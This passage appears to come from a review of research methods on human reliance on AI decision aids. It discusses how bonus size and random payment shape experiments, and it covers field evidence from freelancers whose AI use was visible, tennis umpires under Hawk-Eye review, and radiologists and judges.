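Higher stakes can make an experiment less informative if the budget is fixed. With $14,672, a researcher could study 786 people with an average bonus of $10, or about 105 people with an average bonus of $100. The smaller study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups only if the difference were about 0.55 standard deviations or more. The larger bonus would be worth the money only if it made that difference almost three times as large, or if the researcher wanted to know what people do when $100 is at stake.

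Testing whether stakes change the effect of another factor costs even more. For example, testing whether an explanation of the aid's advice affects people more when a mistake is expensive requires four groups, with and without the explanation at low and high stakes. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the explanation's effect between the two stakes levels would take about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in total. Average bonuses of $100 for the two high-stakes groups alone would cost $157,000. Chancey and colleagues, who asked a similar question about trust and risk, had 88 participants.

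Researchers can save money by testing each person under both conditions. If results in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 197 people instead of 786. But participants then know both rates of pay and may lose interest when the bonus drops, as may have happened in the maze experiment.

Professionals are likely to cost more than ordinary crowd workers because people in well-paid jobs usually need a higher reward to take part. The same bonus would be worth more to participants in lower-income countries, but the commission warned against choosing people merely because they are easy to recruit or manipulate.

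### Paying a random few

Researchers can offer large bonuses more cheaply by paying only some of them. If one participant in ten is eligible for a bonus that averages $100, the bonuses for 786 people cost about $7,900 instead of $78,600. Alternatively, researchers can pay each participant for one answer chosen at random. With 30 decisions, a $10 bonus for a correct answer and 80% accuracy, this reduces the average cost per person from $240 to $8.

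Random payment saves money only if participants give more weight to the size of the bonus than to the odds of receiving it. If they multiply the two, it saves nothing. In the earlier example of the cost-benefit model, checking an aid's advice was worth the effort if a correct answer earned at least 50 cents. If only one answer in 30 counts, the bonus has to rise to $15 to have the same effect, and someone who is right 80% of the time earns an average of $12 under either rule.

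Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016), in *Experimental methods: Pay one or pay all*, point out that paying for only one decision can also prevent several distortions that occur when people accumulate earnings. Someone who has already won a lot may stop trying, and someone who has lost everything may start guessing. A participant may also hedge, for example by following the aid on half the cases and ignoring it on the rest, so that their total does not depend too much on either the aid or their own judgment. People have less reason to do any of these things if only one decision will count and they don't know which.

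Charness and colleagues describe the evidence on payment methods as mixed, but conclude that paying for only some decisions, or paying only some participants, works at least as well as paying for everything. This supports random payment in general, but it may work less well in reliance experiments. Choosing between two gambles takes little effort, so even a small chance of payment may make people choose carefully. Checking an aid takes effort on every trial, and a participant who expects 29 of 30 answers to earn nothing may not bother. Kaur and colleagues also caution that a random bonus could discourage people who perform well, although it might encourage weaker participants.

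Comparing three payment rules would show whether people respond more to average earnings or to the stated amount. One group could earn 50 cents for every correct answer, another 50 cents for one randomly chosen answer if it is correct, and a third $15 for one randomly chosen answer if it is correct. If people care only about average earnings, the first and third groups should check the aid equally often and the second should check it less. If they respond mainly to the stated amount, the third group should check most and the other two should check equally often.

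Participants also have to believe that the draw will take place. Someone in a laboratory can watch the experimenter roll a die, but an online worker has to trust a stranger's promise, and may be unwilling to if earlier researchers made false threats or promises.

Platform rules limit how researchers can run the draw. Prolific's help page for participants forbids researchers to offer prizes or entry to draws and lotteries, but its guidance for researchers allows raffle or lottery payments on top of the minimum reward. The ban appears on a list of payments that Prolific cannot verify, so researchers can probably comply with both rules by drawing the winners themselves and paying them a cash bonus through the platform.

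## Whether larger payments or field studies come closer to real work

Researchers can also afford high stakes by running experiments where incomes are low and a sum within a university's budget is worth a month's earnings to a participant. Two research teams did this, but they studied judgement and skill in general, not reliance on an aid. Other researchers have done field studies of freelancers, tennis umpires and judges, whose reputations already depended on their decisions.

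### A month's income for a right answer

Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 experiments gives little reason to expect much from larger payments. Average results changed more often when researchers introduced performance pay than when they increased it. Camerer and Hogarth thought it too early to stop running expensive experiments, but doubted that very large incentives would have substantial effects. They chose the studies informally, from those they happened to know and those they found in four economics journals from 1990 to 1998.

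They argue that effort helps only people who have the skills a task needs, and that it helps more on some tasks than others. They describe an experiment by Libby and Lipe in which participants studied 28 controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a company. Participants later recalled an average of 12.0 controls if they were paid for each correct item and 9.8 if they were paid a flat fee. When participants only had to recognise the controls in a new list, paying per correct item made little difference (16.3 compared with 15.8).

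Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger sums on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for flat pay, then two more for a possible bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30 or $130. One of the last two answers, chosen at random, determined whether they received it. The median student's monthly income was 12,000 shillings, so the small bonus was about 1% of that and the large one 108%. Everyone in a session could earn the same size of bonus, which the researchers assigned at random.

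The questions came from four well-known tests of faulty reasoning. Some students solved puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shaw and Nave later adapted for their chatbot experiment. Others had to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule, once with numbers and colours and once with the ages of drinkers in a bar. A third test asked about probabilities. In one version, 1% of women have breast cancer, a scan detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also get a positive result. The probability that a woman with a positive scan has cancer is

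(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or about 8%, but people usually give a much higher figure. Each student who took this test answered one question stated in percentages and one stated in numbers of people.

| Question | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus | Extra time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection puzzles | 38% | +10 points | 56 seconds |
| Probability, in percentages | 11% | −3 points | 142 seconds |
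| Probability, in numbers of people | 25% | +8 points | 191 seconds |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | −5 points | 52 seconds |
| Cards about drinkers in a bar | 59% | +3 points | 29 seconds |

The large bonus made students work about 39% longer on average across all the tests, but it significantly improved only their answers to the reflection puzzles. The experiment was large enough to rule out improvements of more than about four points on the percentage question and three on the cards with numbers and colours. It was less precise for the more familiar versions, where it could have missed a gain of ten points.

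The fourth test measured anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Students generated a number from their phone number and year of birth, said whether the answer to a question was above or below it, and then estimated the answer. With the small bonus, estimates rose by about 0.49 for each one-unit increase in the irrelevant number. With the large bonus, the rise was almost the same, about 0.51.

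Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, most of them researchers, to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% when the bonus rose from small to large, which was more than it actually improved.

### What larger sums might do to reliance

None of the Nairobi students had a decision aid, so any conclusion about reliance is an inference. Still, two of the tests resemble problems people have with aids. Interpreting a positive scan is much like judging whether an alarm is genuine, and shifting an estimate towards an irrelevant number resembles shifting it towards bad advice. The chance to earn a month's income did not help with either. The comparison with advice is loose, because people usually have some reason to think an aid knows the answer, whereas the students could see that their phone numbers had nothing to do with the question.

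Even a very large bonus cannot make checking worthwhile for people who lack the knowledge to find the mistake, and many participants in the emissions experiment lacked it. High pay should therefore reduce overreliance most when anyone who checks can easily see the mistake.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a bonus and feedback together raised accuracy by 22 percentage points among people working without the chatbot. In Nairobi, a bonus worth a month's income raised accuracy on similar puzzles by only ten points. The participants and puzzles differed, but the comparison suggests that feedback produced much of Shaw and Nave's effect.

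High stakes at work also have years to take effect. Camerer and Hogarth point out that useful skills develop over years of education and practice, and that incentives surely encourage people to acquire them. A radiologist may read scans well because their career depended on learning how, while a student who hears about a large bonus one minute before a test can only try harder with the skills they already have.

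### When large rewards made people do worse

Very large rewards can reduce performance. In *Large stakes and big mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) found this effect, with some important exceptions, in experiments in the United States and India. In the first experiment, which a 2005 version of the paper describes in detail, 87 residents of a rural Indian town each played six games. They had to fit metal pieces into a frame, repeat sequences of lights, recall digits, steer a ball through a maze, throw balls at a target and roll a ball along two rods.

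The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three pay levels. In each game, a "very good" result earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees, a "good" result earned half as much, and anything worse earned nothing. Average spending in rural India was 495 rupees per person a month, so a player in the highest group could in principle win almost five months' spending over all the games.

| Top payment per game | Share of average monthly spending | Share of possible earnings won | Games with a "very good" result |
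|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 0.8% | 35.4% | 25.6% |
| 40 rupees | 8% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 400 rupees | 81% | 19.5% | 6.3% |

Raising the payment from 4 to 40 rupees made no significant difference, but people who could win 400 rupees did much worse. Ariely and colleagues attribute the drop to choking under pressure. Strong motivation can distract people with thoughts of the money, narrow their attention, or make them think consciously about movements they normally make automatically.

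People in the Indian games played worse even though they had no formula to abandon. In the experiment by Arkes and colleagues, by contrast, paid participants tried to improve on a useful formula and did slightly worse than unpaid ones. According to Camerer and Hogarth, the formula was right 70% of the time, and people scored 66% without incentives and 63% when they earned 10 cents per correct prediction.

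The Nairobi students did not choke under pressure, possibly because they had less to win in total, about one month's income compared with almost five months' spending in India. The tasks may also have mattered. The students had ample time to answer questions on a computer, while the Indian participants had limited attempts at unfamiliar games, some of which required a steady hand. Ariely and colleagues also tested the Indian participants one at a time, so an experimenter's attention may have added to the pressure. The drop in earnings may exaggerate the drop in performance, because a player who just missed the threshold for a "good" result earned nothing.

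The effect of choking under pressure on reliance is hard to predict. A nervous person might accept the aid's answer because they cannot think clearly enough to work out their own, or they might check the advice and misread the evidence. A huge bonus meant to imitate the pressure of surgery could produce either effect, while experienced surgeons might show neither because they are used to the pressure.

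### What a bonus leaves out

A bonus for accuracy depends only on whether the final answer is right. At work, people also care who suffers from a mistake, who gets the blame and how a decision looks to colleagues. An experimenter can put someone else's interests at stake, for example by giving money to a charity for each correct answer. But a participant who costs a charity a few dollars has not injured anyone and will probably not worry much about it.

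Professional duty is even harder to reproduce with payments. A nurse who double-checks a dose because it is part of the job may do so whether or not a correct dose earns a bonus. Small payments can weaken such motives. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students collected donations door to door. Students who received a small commission visited fewer houses and collected less than those who were unpaid. If a small bonus has the same effect on conscientious professionals, paying them in an experiment could make them check an aid less than they would at work.

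Reputation differs from a bonus because other people may judge how a person reached an answer as well as whether it was right. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an excellent aid will have an excellent record, but a manager may wonder what the person contributes. One field experiment measured how much workers' concern about being judged this way affects their reliance.

### Freelancers whose use of AI was visible

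For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers in the United States in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. They had experience in data labelling or similar work and took what appeared to be an ordinary half-hour job for a company called BuildingAI. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would receive an offer to return at twice the rate.

Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After they chose a category, they saw an AI system's recommendation. If it differed from their choice, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them truthfully that the system was right 85% of the time, and that it sometimes failed on images that people find easy.

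A human resources specialist then gave every worker a score that affected their chance of another job. For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each person would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

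| Result | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when they disagreed with the AI | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who matched or beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers followed the AI less when the specialist could see whether they did, and their final answers were less accurate. Both differences are statistically significant. For every ten fewer recommendations they followed, they gave about six fewer correct answers. No worker was as accurate alone as the AI, so most of them already relied on it too little, and being observed made this worse.

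Workers whose AI use was visible did not become better at spotting bad advice. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the private group's switches in the data, that group's gain from using the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the visible groups gained. The visible groups spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly more accurate.

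Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also learned that the company had assured the specialist of their good record on the platform. Almog expected this to reduce the effect, but these workers behaved almost exactly like the other half. In a later questionnaire, some said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, so they had tried to meet them by using the AI less.

The workers' fear of being penalized for using the AI was reasonable. Almog asked 93 workers who returned for the second job to rate 20 real profiles of other workers. These raters had done the task under observation themselves, and their pay depended partly on how accurate their eventual partner was. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points.

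However, the switching rate that the specialist and the raters saw can reflect poor unaided skill as well as a willingness to take advice. A worker who gives many wrong first answers will disagree with the AI more often and have more chances to switch. Workers may therefore have wanted to hide a lack of skill.

To find out what worried the workers, Almog let them choose a compliment for their public feedback. Among those who expected the feedback to reveal whether they used AI more than average, 25.8% chose praise for confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the private group. This suggests that they feared looking unsure of themselves, though the instructions had reminded them that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which could have influenced their choice. The feedback never disclosed anyone's AI use. The university's ethics board had worried that disclosure might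 harm the workers, and Almog dropped it for everyone after about 30% objected.

The money at stake was modest. The chance of being offered the second job ranged from 22% for the lowest-scoring tenth of workers to 40% for the highest, so moving from the bottom to the top was worth an average of $3.60 in pay for that job. Workers did not know this formula, and they may also have hoped for a longer relationship with the company. Because both groups competed for the same jobs, the experiment isolates the effect of being observed and cannot show what higher stakes would do.

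An ordinary laboratory study would have resembled the private condition. It would have paid participants for accuracy, and no employer would have seen how often they followed the advice. Such a study would therefore have overestimated how often these freelancers use AI in front of a client.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

A bonus also does not reproduce the consequence of being overruled in public. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied professional tennis before and after March 2006, when tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, showed the whole stadium whether the umpires had been right.

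Umpires made their calls before they saw Hawk-Eye's result, so it was not a decision aid in the usual sense. But they could still rely on it too much by paying less attention, expecting it to catch their mistakes. The researchers could test for this because the cameras had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before challenges began. They compared 109 men's matches without review to 589 with it, using records of the points and challenges to reconstruct the umpires' original calls.

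Umpires showed no sign of becoming careless. Among balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, although this could be due to chance. The kind of mistake they made clearly changed. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, wrong calls of "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, wrong calls of "out" fell by 4.1 points.

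The rules of tennis may explain this. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally and a player successfully challenges the call, the challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so if a challenge reverses it, the chair umpire has to decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then award the point or have it replayed, which can start another argument.

With review in place, challenges corrected about 34% of the wrong "in" calls near the line but only 22% of the wrong "out" calls, so umpires who wanted only to avoid being overruled should have shifted toward calling balls out. They shifted toward calling them in, and seem to have cared more about the awkward aftermath of a reversed "out" call. Within a match, they also became more likely to call close balls in after a challenge had reversed an "out" call.

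Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, so other differences between them may have contributed to the shift in umpires' calls. When Almog and colleagues compared only events observed both with and without review, the gap between the changes just outside and just inside the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer significant. Review also changed several things at once, including umpires' exposure to embarrassment, their chance to learn from mistakes and whether wrong calls were corrected. The shift appeared stronger in the early rounds than from the quarter-finals on, but this is weak evidence about stakes because organisers tend to give the better umpires the later matches.

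In a laboratory version, participants might watch balls on a screen and lose 10 cents for any wrong call, so they would have no reason to prefer one error to the other. An experimenter could set different penalties, but would first need to know that a replayed point is more unpleasant than a lost one. Researchers discover that kind of detail by studying the real job.

The tennis data are from 2005 to 2009, but newer studies of baseball suggest a similar pattern. In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced a system for challenging ball and strike calls. As Almog and colleagues report, Michopoulos and colleagues found that umpires changed where they drew the line between balls and strikes during games when they faced more challenges of one kind than the other. Lee and colleagues found that umpires adjusted briefly after a challenge overturned a call.

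### Radiologists and judges

Studies of doctors and judges come closer to the decisions reliance research is meant to inform, and these professionals usually see a recommendation before they decide. In a 2023 experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not necessarily improve average performance. Almog counts it among several studies in which professionals underused good recommendations. AI systems have improved since then, so the benefit radiologists would miss by ignoring them today may be different.

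Students in a laboratory could not stand in for radiologists who trust their own judgement too much, and they would be unlikely to share radiologists' tendency to avoid one kind of mistake more than the other. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), whom Almog and colleagues cite, found that less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because missing a real case is the more serious error.

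Several American courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges changed how they used these recommendations when public scrutiny increased. Almog points out that scrutiny in their study was closely tied to the timing of elections. Judges close to an election have both a larger audience and more to lose, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. A laboratory experiment could easily vary them separately, but it could not reproduce the risk of losing an election.

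According to Almog and colleagues, Albright (2026) found that lenient bail recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the underlying information about risk was the same. This is consistent with judges using the recommendation to protect themselves from blame, since they can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. Laboratory participants who earn a bonus for correct predictions do not need such an excuse, so a laboratory version of the study might have found no effect.

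Concern for reputation may therefore have increased reliance among judges and reduced it among freelancers. This is probably because a recommendation lets judges share responsibility for a disaster, while using AI takes away the credit freelancers want for their skill. Doctors may face both pressures, since a patient might sue over a missed tumour and a colleague might look down on a doctor who always agrees with the software.

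### Real consequences, less control

Field researchers often cannot tell whether a decision was right. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 800 defendants. A judge releases 700, of whom 70 (10%) fail to return to court, and detains the other 100. The judge's overrides were no better than chance if 10 of those 100 would have failed to return, but if 40 would have, the judge noticed something the algorithm missed. The court's records would be identical either way, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done.

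Even with a complete record, researchers could measure how often judges follow an algorithm's recommendations but not whether they follow them too often or too seldom, because there is no agreed right answer. Judges may know things about a defendant that the algorithm does not, so an override is not necessarily a mistake. People also disagree about how many unnecessary detentions are justified to prevent one missed court date.

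Field studies also give researchers less control. They cannot ask a court to plant errors in its risk scores, so they have to use changes that happen for other reasons, such as an election or a new rule, and these usually alter several things at once. Almog's study of freelancers is an exception, because he could assign the conditions at random and knew the right category for every image. He could do this only because mislabelling a picture of an oven harms no one. In tennis, the cameras supplied the right answers, but the researchers could not choose which tournaments had review.

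### Running the same task in both settings

A laboratory experiment and a separate field study usually differ in more than their stakes, so comparing them rarely shows where the laboratory result is wrong. In both *When Thinking Pays Off* and Almog's field experiment, people sorted distorted images into 16 categories with an AI's help. But participants in *When Thinking Pays Off* saw the AI's suggestion before they answered and had only five minutes for the whole set, so a difference in reliance could come from seeing the suggestion first, the time limit or the real job in the field study.

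A paired design would remove these differences. Researchers would recruit workers from one pool, give everyone the same images, advice and instructions, and randomly assign them to three groups. They would tell the first group that it was a research study with flat pay, tell the second that it was a study with a bonus for accuracy, and hire the third for a real job with a chance of more work. The bonus would be a good substitute for the job's consequences, at least for this task, if the bonus group relied on the AI about as much as the employees did, but not if it behaved like the flat-pay group.

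Almog came close to this. In a companion experiment, he gave the same image task to participants on Prolific and found that concern about how others see them can reduce people's use of AI even when it has no effect on their earnings. Together, the two experiments show that freelancers looking for work are not the only people who react to being watched. But the platform and the financial consequences both changed between the experiments, so the difference between their results cannot measure what the laboratory setting itself leaves out.

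Researchers could compare paid studies with real work in hospitals. They could mix old scans with known outcomes into the scans that radiologists read with an AI system on an ordinary day, and ask the same radiologists to read similar old scans in a paid study. Some of the AI's recommendations on the old scans would be wrong, but no patient's care would depend on them. The radiologists would have to agree beforehand to receive test cases without knowing which scans they were. Knowing that some scans were tests might make them more careful with every scan, and reading the extra scans would take time from patients waiting for results.
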